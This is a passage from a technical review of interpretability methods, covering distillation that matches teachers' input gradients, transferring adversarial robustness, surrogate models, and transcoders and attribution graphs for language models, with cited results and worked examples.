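The derivation implies that adding noise could replace computing Jacobians, with less computation. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, tested whether this holds in practice by comparing the Jacobians of students and teachers after training on CIFAR-10. Adding Gaussian noise brought the Jacobians hardly any closer together than plain distillation did.

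The likely reason is that a random step of length r in 3,072 dimensions has, on average, only 1/3,072 of its squared length in any one direction. If the student's slope is wrong in a single direction, random noise adds about r²/3,072 times the squared slope error to the loss, whereas a step of the same length in that direction would add r² times the squared error. Nam and colleagues therefore used the teacher to choose the steps. They gave the teacher's outputs random weights, computed the gradient of the weighted sum, and moved the image a short way along it. Students trained on these images had Jacobians clearly more like the teacher's.

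On CIFAR-100, the method raised accuracy from 80.5% with plain distillation to 81.9%, while Gaussian noise gave 80.4%. On CIFAR-10, all three gave about 94%. Better gradients may not explain all of the gain on CIFAR-100. The teacher was an ensemble of four networks, and Nam and colleagues designed the steps to reach images on which the four disagree, so that the student could learn their differences.

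### Small and large datasets

Srinivas and Fleuret tested the explicit penalty on CIFAR-100. Their nine-layer teacher, trained on the whole dataset, reached 64.78% accuracy. The four-layer students were trained on between 1 and 500 images per class. The table shows the students' test accuracy in percent.

| What the student matched | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
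| Labels | 5.69 | 13.9 | 20.03 | 37.6 | 44.92 | 54.28 |
| Labels and outputs | 12.13 | 26.97 | 33.92 | 46.47 | 50.92 | 56.65 |
| Labels and Jacobians | 6.78 | 23.94 | 32.03 | 45.71 | 51.47 | 53.44 |
| Labels, outputs and Jacobians | 13.78 | 33.39 | 39.55 | 49.49 | 52.43 | 54.57 |
| Outputs | 10.73 | 28.56 | 33.6 | 45.73 | 50.15 | 56.59 |
| Outputs and Jacobians | 13.09 | 33.31 | 38.16 | 47.79 | 50.06 | 51.33 |

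With 5 images per class, adding the teacher's Jacobians to the labels and outputs used for training raised the student's accuracy from 26.97% to 33.39%. With the full dataset, adding them lowered accuracy from 56.65% to 54.57%. Without labels, adding them lowered accuracy by more, and the student was less accurate than one trained on labels alone. One explanation, which the experiment does not test, is that a small student may lack the capacity to match both the outputs and the Jacobians of a larger teacher, and that with plenty of data the outputs already provide most of the information it needs.

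Czarnecki and colleagues found a similar pattern on simpler problems. They trained networks to reproduce seven standard test functions from 20, 100 or 10,000 points. Adding the functions' slopes to the training data reduced the error on six of them, most strongly when there were few points. They also distilled networks that play Atari games into smaller ones. Adding gradients brought the students' actions closer to the teachers', again mainly when data was scarce, though the difference was small on Pong.

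Ackley's function was the exception among the seven. Its surface is very bumpy, and training on slopes helped only when there were enough points to capture the bumps. For example, suppose a teacher computes x + 0.01 sin(1000x). A ripple only 0.01 high makes its slope at 0 equal to 11. A student that extends this slope in a straight line predicts 1.1 at x = 0.1, where the teacher returns 0.095. The gradients of ordinary image classifiers also fluctuate sharply between similar images, so a student with little data could end up fitting slopes that hold only very close to the training images.

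A more recent theoretical paper, *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (Fisher, Li and colleagues, 2025), predicts instead that gradients help mainly when a model has few parameters relative to its data. The analysis covers networks with one hidden layer whose inner weights stay random, so that training adjusts only the output weights. It gives the error as the numbers of inputs, parameters and examples grow in proportion. When these networks had far more parameters than data, gradients slightly improved the predicted slopes but made the predicted outputs worse, even without noise in the data.

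On CIFAR-100, by contrast, training the student on the teacher's gradients as well as on labels and the teacher's outputs raised accuracy when images were scarce and the student had many parameters per example. It lowered accuracy only on the full dataset, where the student had the fewest parameters per example. The inner weights of the CIFAR-100 students did learn, which may explain why the results differ. Neither result supports training a student on gradients whenever they are available.

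### Gradient losses in deep networks

Srinivas and Fleuret tried to transfer knowledge from a 34-layer network trained on ImageNet to a nine-layer student learning to classify photographs in MIT Scenes, a dataset with 67 classes. When they matched Jacobians at the output, training could not reduce the Jacobian loss at all.

A further experiment matched the gradients of intermediate layers. It summed each layer's squared activations over the channels to get a coarse map, then compared the student's and teacher's gradients of the map's largest value with respect to the input pixels. The table shows how far the Jacobian loss fell when different pairs of layers were matched, using 10 images per class.

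| Teacher layer | Student layer | Fall in Jacobian loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 25.88% | 22.39% |
| 15 | 4 | 15.59% | 21.98% |
| 27 | 6 | 11.55% | 20.45% |
| 33 | 8 | 1.25% | 20.03% |

Even at the shallowest pair, about three quarters of the loss remained, so these students' gradients were still far from the teacher's. The accuracy gains from adding Jacobians were correspondingly small, between 0.07 and 1.5 percentage points across five dataset sizes. Starting the student from weights pretrained on ImageNet worked far better, reaching 57.65% accuracy at 25 images per class, compared with 47.31% for the best student that learned from the teacher.

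Training a student to match its teacher's input gradients requires computing how each weight affects the student's own input gradients, which means differentiating the backward pass. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that this training signal suffers from a "second-order" vanishing gradient, fading as it passes through many layers although the ordinary training signal does not.

ReLUs create another difficulty because a penalty on slopes can adjust the weights within a linear piece but provides no gradient for moving the piece's borders. Suppose the teacher computes x and the student computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − b) with b = 0.9. At x = 1, the teacher returns 1 and has a slope of 1, but the student returns 0.9 and has a slope of 0. Raising b above 1 would correct both the output and the slope. Minimizing the output loss, (1 − b)², increases b. But the student's slope is 0 for every positive b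 below 1, so the gradient penalty stays constant as b changes. A smooth activation such as softplus would avoid this particular problem.

### The cost of a full Jacobian

The main obstacle for language models is the memory and computation that the Jacobian requires. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, embeddings with 4,096 entries and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the Jacobian for a single prediction has 1,000 × 4,096 × 128,000 entries, or about 5 × 10¹¹. Storing it at two bytes per entry would take about a terabyte, and computing it would take 128,000 backward passes. A training program would need the Jacobian of both networks for each of the roughly 1,000 predictions in a text of that length.

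Czarnecki and colleagues avoid computing the full Jacobian by comparing random projections. At each training step, they draw a random vector, take its dot product with the outputs of each network, and train the student to match the teacher's gradient of this number. Averaged over many draws, the penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the full Jacobians. In the Atari experiments, they projected log-probabilities, so adding the same function to every logit could not affect the comparison.

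A single random projection can miss an error completely. If the student's slope is too high by 1 for one output and too low by 1 for another, the errors cancel when projected onto (1, 1) but add up to 2 when projected onto (1, −1). With 128,000 outputs, each projection mostly combines slopes for tokens the model would hardly ever produce.

Matching the gradient of only one output takes less computation. Srinivas and Fleuret used the output for the correct class, and suggest the teacher's largest output when there are no labels. Training then ignores the slopes of the other outputs, so the student's probabilities can respond to an input differently from the teacher's. Suppose the teacher's logits for two classes have slopes of 3 and 0 with respect to one input, and the student's have slopes of 3 and 3. The first slope matches, but changing that input shifts the teacher's probabilities and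 leaves the student's unchanged, because the student's two logits move together.

Jafari, Rezagholizadeh and Ghodsi (2023), in *Improved knowledge distillation by utilizing backward pass knowledge in neural networks*, reject random projections on the grounds that computing the Jacobian before projecting it is too expensive, especially with a large vocabulary. This step is unnecessary, because a program can form the weighted sum of outputs first and then differentiate it once. Their own method uses the gradient of the squared distance between the two networks' outputs, which is also a single vector:

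∇‖S(x) − T(x)‖² = 2 Σᵢ (Sᵢ − Tᵢ)(∇Sᵢ − ∇Tᵢ)

The formula multiplies each difference in slopes by the difference in outputs, so it discards any difference in slopes where the outputs agree. For example, the teacher x² and the constant student 1 both output 1 at x = 1, so the formula gives a gradient of 0 there even though their slopes differ by 2.

Jafari and colleagues follow this gradient uphill, rather than matching it, to move from the training examples to inputs where the networks disagree. They then distil on those inputs too. A tiny network for recognising handwritten digits reached 91.45% accuracy with this method, compared with 88.04% for ordinary distillation with random noise. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, the average gain was about 1.5%.

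For text, the method moves the student's embeddings and converts them into teacher embeddings with a matrix. This matrix is a least-squares fit over the vocabulary, so the teacher receives only an approximation of each token's real embedding, even before the embeddings are moved.

### Transferring robustness through gradients

Adversarially trained networks have smoother gradients than ordinary ones, so a student might gain some of their robustness by learning to match their gradients. Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, tried this with a teacher adversarially trained on another dataset. They gave the teacher a new final layer for the student's task and trained the student on unaltered images, with two terms added to the usual loss. One was the squared difference between the two networks' gradients on the same image. The other trained the student to produce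 gradients that a discriminator, a separate network trained to tell the two networks' gradients apart, would misclassify as the teacher's.

In the main experiment, the teacher was trained on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and the student classified CIFAR-10 images. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, and took between 5 and 100 steps to find the most damaging change. The table shows accuracy in percent.

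| Network | No attack | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust network with a new final layer | 77.2 | 33.9 | 24.9 | 22.5 |
| Student, images enlarged by a fixed rule | 88.7 | 52.5 | 45.1 | 43.0 |
| Student, images enlarged by a learned filter | 93.2 | 58.8 | 32.4 | 18.7 |
| Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | 87.3 | 55.5 | 45.9 | 45.3 |

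The fixed-rule student came within about two percentage points of adversarial training under the strongest attack. Each epoch took 347 seconds, compared with 815 for adversarial training, not counting the time needed to make the teacher robust. The learned-filter student did better than the fixed-rule student under the 5-step attack but much worse under the stronger attacks, with less than half the fixed-rule student's accuracy at 100 steps. This casts doubt on another result, in which a student whose teacher was trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, got 63.6% under 5 steps and 43.5% under 20. Chan and colleagues report no stronger attacks on that student.

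Most of the robustness came from the discriminator rather than from matching gradients image by image. In a test on CIFAR-100, accuracy under a 20-step attack was 21.7% with both additions, 16.0% with only the discriminator and 3.9% with only the squared difference. The discriminator receives gradients without their images, so a student could fool it with realistic gradients that belong to the wrong images. The experiments therefore show that training a network to have gradients like a robust network's can make it robust, but they are much weaker evidence that the student relies on the same pixels as its teacher.

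### Guiding a student with attribution maps

A student can also take its teacher's attributions as extra input. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) use this to rank attribution methods in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation via Attention-Guided Knowledge Distillation*. They reason that an attribution map capturing how the teacher connects its input to its output should help a student produce the same output.

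They started with a trained translation model and computed how much each word of the source sentence contributed to each word of the translation. They rescaled these scores to between 0 and 1 and combined them with the attention scores of an untrained student, which then learned from 220,000 sentence pairs. Multiplying the two sets of scores worked best. The table gives BLEU scores for German-to-English translation. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. The reference is a human translation in the first column of results and the teacher's translation in the second.

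| Map given to the student | Human translation | Teacher's translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 54.6 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 59.7 |
| Gradient times input | 33.7 | 66.5 |
| Plain gradient | 33.8 | 66.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 66.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 67.3 |
| Gradient times activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 70.0 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 74.2 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 75.4 |

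Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the input and randomly chosen baselines, was the weakest method. The methods ranked similarly for French and Arabic. With maps from a second, larger teacher, attention did worse and value zeroing ranked first for every language.

These gains can't be used to improve translation in practice, because the student also receives the map at test time, and computing the map requires the finished translation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and use the scores only to compare methods. Even so, a map can score well by leaking the answer. A map that shows which source word goes with each position in the translation reveals the word order, whether or not it describes how the teacher found that order.

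Random maps lowered the German score to 23.0 and nearly diagonal maps lowered it to 21.6. These controls show that the useful maps contain information about the sentence pair, but they do not show that this information concerns the teacher's computation. A better control would be to align the two sentences without using the teacher. If that alignment helped the student as much as the attention map did, the test would be measuring alignment rather than the teacher's computation.

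Maps also seem to help the student more when a transformer can easily reproduce them. Nourbakhsh and colleagues drew this conclusion after training another transformer to predict each method's maps from the two sentences. The better it predicted the three highest-scoring source words for each translated word, the more the maps helped the student, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. This gives attention maps an advantage that has little to do with faithfulness, because a transformer produced them.

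The comparison between the methods was also uneven. Nourbakhsh and colleagues averaged the attention maps over every layer but took most of the gradient maps from the first. They also reduced each word's vector of gradient scores to its length, which removed the signs, so a word that made the translation less likely could get a high score.

### Gradient matching in language models

Very little work published in 2025 and 2026 covers matching input gradients in language-model distillation. The usual objective is still to match next-token probabilities. *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (2025) concerns the models' logits, although "score" often means the gradient of a log-probability. *UniSD* (2026), a framework in which a language model learns from a version of itself, can also match hidden states.

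The methods most similar to gradient matching either train a model to match attributions or add attributions to its input images. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes training a compact text classifier so that its integrated gradients agree with word scores from an external source. *Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a method for compressing image classifiers that computes the teacher's integrated gradients once, before training, and overlays the resulting maps on some of the student's images. The loss in this method does not include gradients.

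Training on altered inputs has had more success in language models. Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, trained students with 135 million and 0.5 billion parameters from scratch. For an early part of training, they fed both teacher and student altered embeddings, for example by blending pairs of neighbouring tokens or adding a random mixture of other tokens. Blending neighbours worked best and reduced the loss by 0.025 nats for the smaller student and 0.020 for the larger. A reduction of 0.025 means the student assigns about 2.5% more probability to the correct token on average. This is small, but it exceeds the 0.017 nats by which ordinary distillation had improved the smaller student over training without a teacher.

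According to the derivation from noise, this method might seem to match gradients indirectly. An experiment by Cai and colleagues suggests that it mostly doesn't. When they added noise only to the teacher's input, the smaller student kept about 90% of the gain. With squared error and small noise, the loss in that case is

E[(T(x + ξ) − S(x))²] ≈ (T(x) − S(x))² + σ²‖∇T(x)‖²

The last term contains the teacher's gradient but not the student's, so it does not constrain the student's gradient. Adding noise only to the student's input gave about a third of the gain. Cai and colleagues suggest that noisy targets stop the student from fitting unstable details of the teacher's predictions. In support of this, averaging four noisy predictions helped less than using one, although the targets are the same on average.

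### Matched gradients and different computations

Even a student that matched its teacher's outputs and gradients at every possible input could compute them differently. Suppose the teacher multiplies its two inputs, x₁x₂, and the student computes

¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The two formulas are equal everywhere, so their slopes and curvatures are equal too. At (3, 1), both return 3 and have the gradient (1, 3). But the student gets 3 by subtracting 1 from 4. Setting its first squared term to zero changes its output to −1, and the teacher has no component that plays the same role.

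Srinivas and Fleuret point out that different weights can produce the same Jacobian, for instance if hidden neurons swap places. They count this as an advantage because it is part of what allows a student to have a different architecture from its teacher. It also limits what someone can learn about the teacher by studying the student. Where the gradients match, the two networks have the same saliency map, but a circuit found in the student may not exist in the teacher.

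Matching hidden states as well as gradients would further constrain how the student computes its outputs, but only at the layers researchers choose to match. Between those layers, the student could still transform the activations differently from the teacher. Researchers could test for this by patching corresponding activations in both networks and comparing the effects on the output. If the architectures differ, however, many of the teacher's activations may have no counterpart in the student.

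## Replacing a network with a simpler copy

A student network is usually as hard to understand as its teacher, whereas a surrogate is simple enough to inspect. A surrogate may copy the whole network, as a linear formula or a decision tree does, or only some of its layers.

### Fitting a surrogate

Researchers fit a surrogate to a network's outputs on a sample of inputs. Fidelity measures how well the two models agree. For a classifier, it is usually the share of inputs to which both models assign the same label. For a numerical output, it is often R², the share of the variance in the network's output that the surrogate accounts for.

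A surrogate's fidelity depends on how the inputs are distributed. Suppose a network computes x² and the surrogate is a straight line. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1 and an R² of 0.94. If they are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best line is flat and its R² is 0.

Researchers often lack a network's training data, for example because it contains medical or financial records, so they have to invent inputs to fit the simpler copy. In *Explaining Neural Networks without Access to Training Data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on networks trained on eight real datasets. They fitted decision trees to each network's predictions on 10,000 random inputs, then compared the trees with the network on real test data. With the best sampling method, the trees agreed with the networks 73.2% of the time on average. On one breast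 cancer dataset, trees fitted to normally distributed inputs agreed with the network on only 31.9% of patients, which is worse than guessing. Sampling more inputs did not improve agreement.

The resulting explanations can contain serious errors. One such tree, for a network that predicts credit card defaults, predicted that anyone whose last payment exceeded a certain amount would not default, regardless of their payment history. The tree's fidelity was low, but nobody could have measured that and noticed the mistake without the real data. Marton and colleagues instead use a second network to predict a decision tree directly from the first network's weights. This raised the average fidelity to 86.2%, although sampling still did better on two of the eight datasets.

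### High fidelity and poor predictions

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, asks whether a surrogate that closely matches a network also captures what makes the network accurate. The paper defines a linearity score, the R² between a network f and the linear function g that best fits its outputs:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

A score of 1 means the network behaves like a linear formula on the data. A network trained on x·sin(x) scored about zero.

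On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the network had a linearity score of 0.92, meaning the linear surrogate closely matched its predictions. But the surrogate predicted the real costs less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. Eshbaugh reported an R² of 0.67 for the surrogate, 0.78 for the directly trained linear model, and 0.87 for the network.

This result is possible only because of the network's own errors. If the network returned the true average cost for every kind of customer, the best linear fit to its outputs would also be the best linear fit to the data. Still, the gap is surprisingly large. If all the scores came from the same data and both linear fits were optimal, adding the difference between the two linear models to the network's output would raise its R² by 0.11, to 0.98. A well-trained network is unlikely to have an error so easy to correct, so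 some of the gap may come from differences between the fitting and test data. Eshbaugh gives no error ranges for these scores.

In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using the middle 80% of the income range, and tested it there and at both ends. The linearity score was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the top 10%. In the middle range, the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's, but in the top 10% it was 0.086 lower, because the network had become much less accurate. The linearity score didn't reveal this change, since it measures fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate agrees with the network. Someone explaining the network needs that agreement, but it can't show whether either model's predictions are accurate.

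### Transcoders

Linear models and trees copy a network's outputs without representing the steps inside it. Transcoders instead copy one layer at a time. A transformer's MLP layers transform the vector at each position in the text. Each has thousands of neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated concepts. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) proposed replacing an MLP with a transcoder, a wider layer in which only a few units, called features, are active at once.

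A transcoder takes the MLP's input h and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

where z holds the features' activations and ŷ is the estimate of the MLP's output y. Each feature has an encoder, the direction it detects in the input, and a decoder, the direction it adds to the output. The function σ sets most features to zero, either by keeping only the k largest (TopK) or by removing those below a learned threshold (JumpReLU). Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same structure but reconstruct the activations they receive. An SAE can therefore show what a layer's activations contain, while a transcoder is also meant to show how the MLP computes its output.

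Korznikov and colleagues compared a transcoder with an SAE trained on the MLP's output in their sparse language model, where the MLP's true components are known. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower, and its decoders were 53% more similar to the true vectors. This was a favourable test, since the MLP in that model really is a sparse sum of components.

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but can write to the output of every MLP from that layer onwards. The estimate for layer ℓ is

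ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

where a^{ℓ′} holds the activations of the features that read from layer ℓ′. The training loss adds up the squared errors ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² over the layers, plus a penalty for each active feature:

λ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · aᵢ)

The penalty levels off as the activation aᵢ grows, so it mainly discourages using many features. If c‖W_dec,i‖ is 1, the penalty is 0.995λ for a single feature with an activation of 3 and 2.28λ for three features that each have an activation of 1.

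### The replacement model and its error terms

Swapping every MLP for its transcoder estimate produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for an 18-layer language model, using their largest cross-layer transcoder, which had 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They chose prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate may be higher on easier text.

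The transcoder's average reconstruction error was only about 11.5%, but errors compound. An error in one layer changes the input to the next, and the transcoder was trained only on inputs from the original model.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They record the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate, then add it back as a constant called an error term. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation scale factors at their values for that prompt. The local replacement model then reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly.

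The exact match holds only for that prompt. Suppose an MLP computes x² and its transcoder computes 1.5x. At x = 2, the true output is 4 and the estimate is 3, so an error term of 1 makes them equal. With the same error term, the estimate at x = 3 is 5.5, but the true output is 9. Because the error term is a constant, it also leaves the transcoder's slope at 1.5, while the true slope at x = 2 is 4.

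### Drawing an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features in the local replacement model influence one another and the output. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The edge from feature s to a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · d_sᵀ J e_t

where a_s is the activation of s, d_s is its decoder, e_t is the encoder of t, and J is the Jacobian of the frozen network between them. For a cross-layer feature, the formula adds up this product over the layers it writes to. A program computes J by backpropagation but blocks the gradient at the MLP outputs, the attention weights and the normalisation factors. Everything that remains is linear, so the edge is an exact version of gradient times input for this frozen network.

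A feature's activation before the threshold is the sum of its incoming edges and any constant bias. If two earlier features contribute 1.0 and −0.3 and an error term contributes 0.2, the total is 0.9. Error terms have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show what produced the 0.2.

One of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the right letter in the right position, and these lead to the output. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, an effect the graph leaves out because attention is frozen.

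Even short prompts produce large graphs. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that a graph for Gemma-2-2B typically contains 600 to 5,000 features and may take an experienced person about two hours to read. Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs to roughly a tenth of the nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

### Testing the graphs on the original model

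Since the replacement model may work differently from the original, Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by switching off one feature at a time in the original model and measuring the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graphs was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs identify strong connections, though a rank correlation does not measure how well the graphs predict the size of an effect.

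Birardi and Paulo tested groups of features instead. Their program groups the features in a graph by concept, such as "Texas" or "say Austin". To make the model name a different state's capital, they suppressed the groups for the original state and amplified those for the new one. This worked for 72.8% of pairs of states, compared with 0.7% when they used random features from the same layers and 4.2% when they used the features with the most influence in the graph. The method worked less often for company founders (41.7%) and painters (18.9%).

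The researchers tried several combinations of groups and many strengths for each pair, and counted a success if any of them worked. The controls were also given several attempts, so the comparison is still informative. However, it shows only that the features can steer the answer when strongly amplified, not that the model normally reaches its answer through the steps in the graph.

Cross-layer transcoders make this gap harder to close because they can skip steps. Suppose one layer detects that a and b are both present, and the next combines this result with c. A cross-layer feature could detect a, b and c together in the first layer and write the final result directly into the second. The sparsity penalty favours this because it uses one active feature instead of two, but the intermediate step disappears. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates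 this in a small Boolean network whose true computation is known.

Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case in a real model. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model does reinforce these features across layers, the graph omits it.

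### Features that copy single neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) asked what transcoders offer beyond the neurons a model already has. They studied 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

The MLPs in these models are gated, meaning each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the input. Its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign corresponds to a different input direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treated each neuron as two features, one per sign, and kept only the strongest activations for each token, usually 32 to 128. This turned the MLP itself into a sparse layer that they could compare with a transcoder.

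Ameisen and colleagues found raw neurons worse than transcoders at reconstructing MLP outputs and reproducing the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result until they trained one linear map per layer to correct the output of the remaining neurons. The corrected neurons still had a much higher reconstruction error than transcoders, but they kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence.

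The two measures can disagree because later layers don't use every part of an MLP's output equally. Suppose the true output is (1, 10) and later layers use only the first number. A copy that returns (1, 0) has a squared error of 100 but leaves the prediction unchanged, while a copy that returns (0, 10) has a squared error of 1 but changes the prediction. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

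The comparison was not quite even, because the linear maps were trained partly to reduce KL divergence, whereas transcoders are normally trained to reconstruct the MLP's output. Part of the neurons' advantage may come from this difference. Gemma Scope, Google's set of transcoders for Gemma, kept an advantage over neurons in attribution graphs. With 10 to 100 active features per token, its graphs traced more of the influence on the output through features, and less through error terms, than graphs from neurons did. The TopK transcoders did not have this advantage.

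Many transcoder features are near copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up only 8.9% of the transcoder's features but 63.8% of its activations. In Gemma 3 27B, they made up 82.8% of activations.

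These are among the higher figures. The share of activations ranged from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders when averaged over the later half of each model's layers, using the stricter threshold of 0.7. It was usually lower in earlier layers. In attribution graphs, neuron features made up about 40% or more of the features in the last third of the layers for nearly every transcoder tested.

Features that closely match neurons also appear in known circuits. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and zeroing them lowers accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the layer's output, and removing all of them lowered accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely matched neurons lowered it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. They regard those 24 as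 artefacts of incomplete training, but removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by a further 45 percentage points, so they seem to matter once the others are gone.

### Variation between training runs

If a feature reflects something real in the MLP, a second transcoder trained from a different random start should learn it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that had a close match in the other run.

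| Features in the transcoder | Neuron features | Features found in both runs | Neuron features found in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 8,100 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 14,200 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 11,500 | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Nearly all the neuron features recurred, but most other features did not. Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number that recurred. Even with a million features, about 22,000 recurred, close to 20,480, the number of features from the layer's neurons, counting each sign separately.

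The result depends on the type of transcoder. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four-fifths of the recurring features were not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what these features represent. The variation in TopK transcoders may partly reflect too little training. The encoders of their non-neuron features stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, and features that start in different directions and barely move will end up different.

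### The mismatch in slopes

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether transcoders respond to small input changes as the MLP does. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active features,

J = Σ_f d_f e_fᵀ

where e_f and d_f are the feature's encoder and decoder. They compared this matrix with the MLP's own Jacobian using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3. Neuron features alone also gave about 0.3, and all the other features together gave only about 0.05. The strongest neurons, with no correction, matched or exceeded the full transcoder in the later layers.

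A similarity of 0.3 is low, because even after the best possible rescaling, the transcoder's Jacobian would account for only 9% of the squared size of the MLP's. But a sparse copy could not reach 1, because a Jacobian made from 47 active features can cover at most 47 independent directions. If an MLP responded equally strongly in 2,560 directions, the best possible copy with 47 features would have a similarity of only 0.14. Real MLPs respond unevenly, so their limit is higher. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated this limit for each layer and found that the strongest neurons reached most of it.

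This matters for attribution graphs because they never use the MLP's own Jacobian. The backward pass stops at each MLP's output, and influence continues only through the transcoder's features. Every path through a feature therefore uses that feature's contribution to the transcoder's Jacobian. If that contribution does not resemble the MLP's Jacobian, the path can be exact for the replacement model but wrong about how a small change would spread through the original. Error terms don't correct this because they are constants. Paths through neuron features in later layers are best supported, while paths through other features need testing in the original model.

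The non-neuron features may still be useful despite the poor match in slopes, because the comparison gives equal weight to every direction in which the input could change, including directions in which real activations never vary. In the earlier two-feature example, where x₂ is always twice x₁, the functions 4x₁ and 2x₂ agree on all the data, yet the cosine similarity of their gradients is zero. Transcoders are trained on real activations, so they could similarly match the network for changes that occur in practice but not for others. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only slopes and acknowledge that they did not measure faithfulness under larger interventions.

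### Rare and specific concepts

Transcoders have a clearer advantage in detecting narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the single feature that best distinguished the pair from text containing only one of the words. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated this feature contained the pair. It did for 75.6% of pairs with a Gemma Scope transcoder and for none with Gemma 3 4B's neurons.

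The advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder succeeded on 2.6% of pairs, while one trained to work at several sizes succeeded on 21.7%. The neurons of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, succeeded on 20.1%, perhaps because such models have many more neurons. In all eight models tested, the best single neuron slightly outperformed the best single transcoder feature on average across 113 broader classification tasks, on topics such as sentiment and programming languages.

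Transcoders can also separate a neuron's different meanings. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings were active in one layer. The transcoder had features specifically for "red", each combining two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such concepts separately. A feature can reliably activate on the text "social security" even if the MLP does nothing special with that phrase. Transcoders may therefore be more useful for finding what information is present than for tracing how the model uses it.

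Tracing a network's own neurons can be a practical alternative. Shabalin and Piotrowski used RelP to build a neuron graph of how Gemma 3 27B expresses distress after users repeatedly reject its answers to impossible puzzles. They selected 41 neurons from the graph and reversed and amplified their output weights. The share of conversations with clear signs of distress fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general tests did not change.

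### Training copies to be faithful

Transcoders are trained to reconstruct the network's outputs accurately, which does not guarantee that they follow the same steps as the network. One possible remedy is to train directly on a measure of how well the attribution graph explains the model. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CLT-Forge*, which presents an open-source library for cross-layer transcoders. They optimised the replacement score, the share of influence from the input to the output that passes through features rather than error terms. The results were "unstable and noisy", so the library uses reconstruction error as a proxy. Even a high replacement score would not show that the steps match, because it describes paths within the replacement model rather than the original network.

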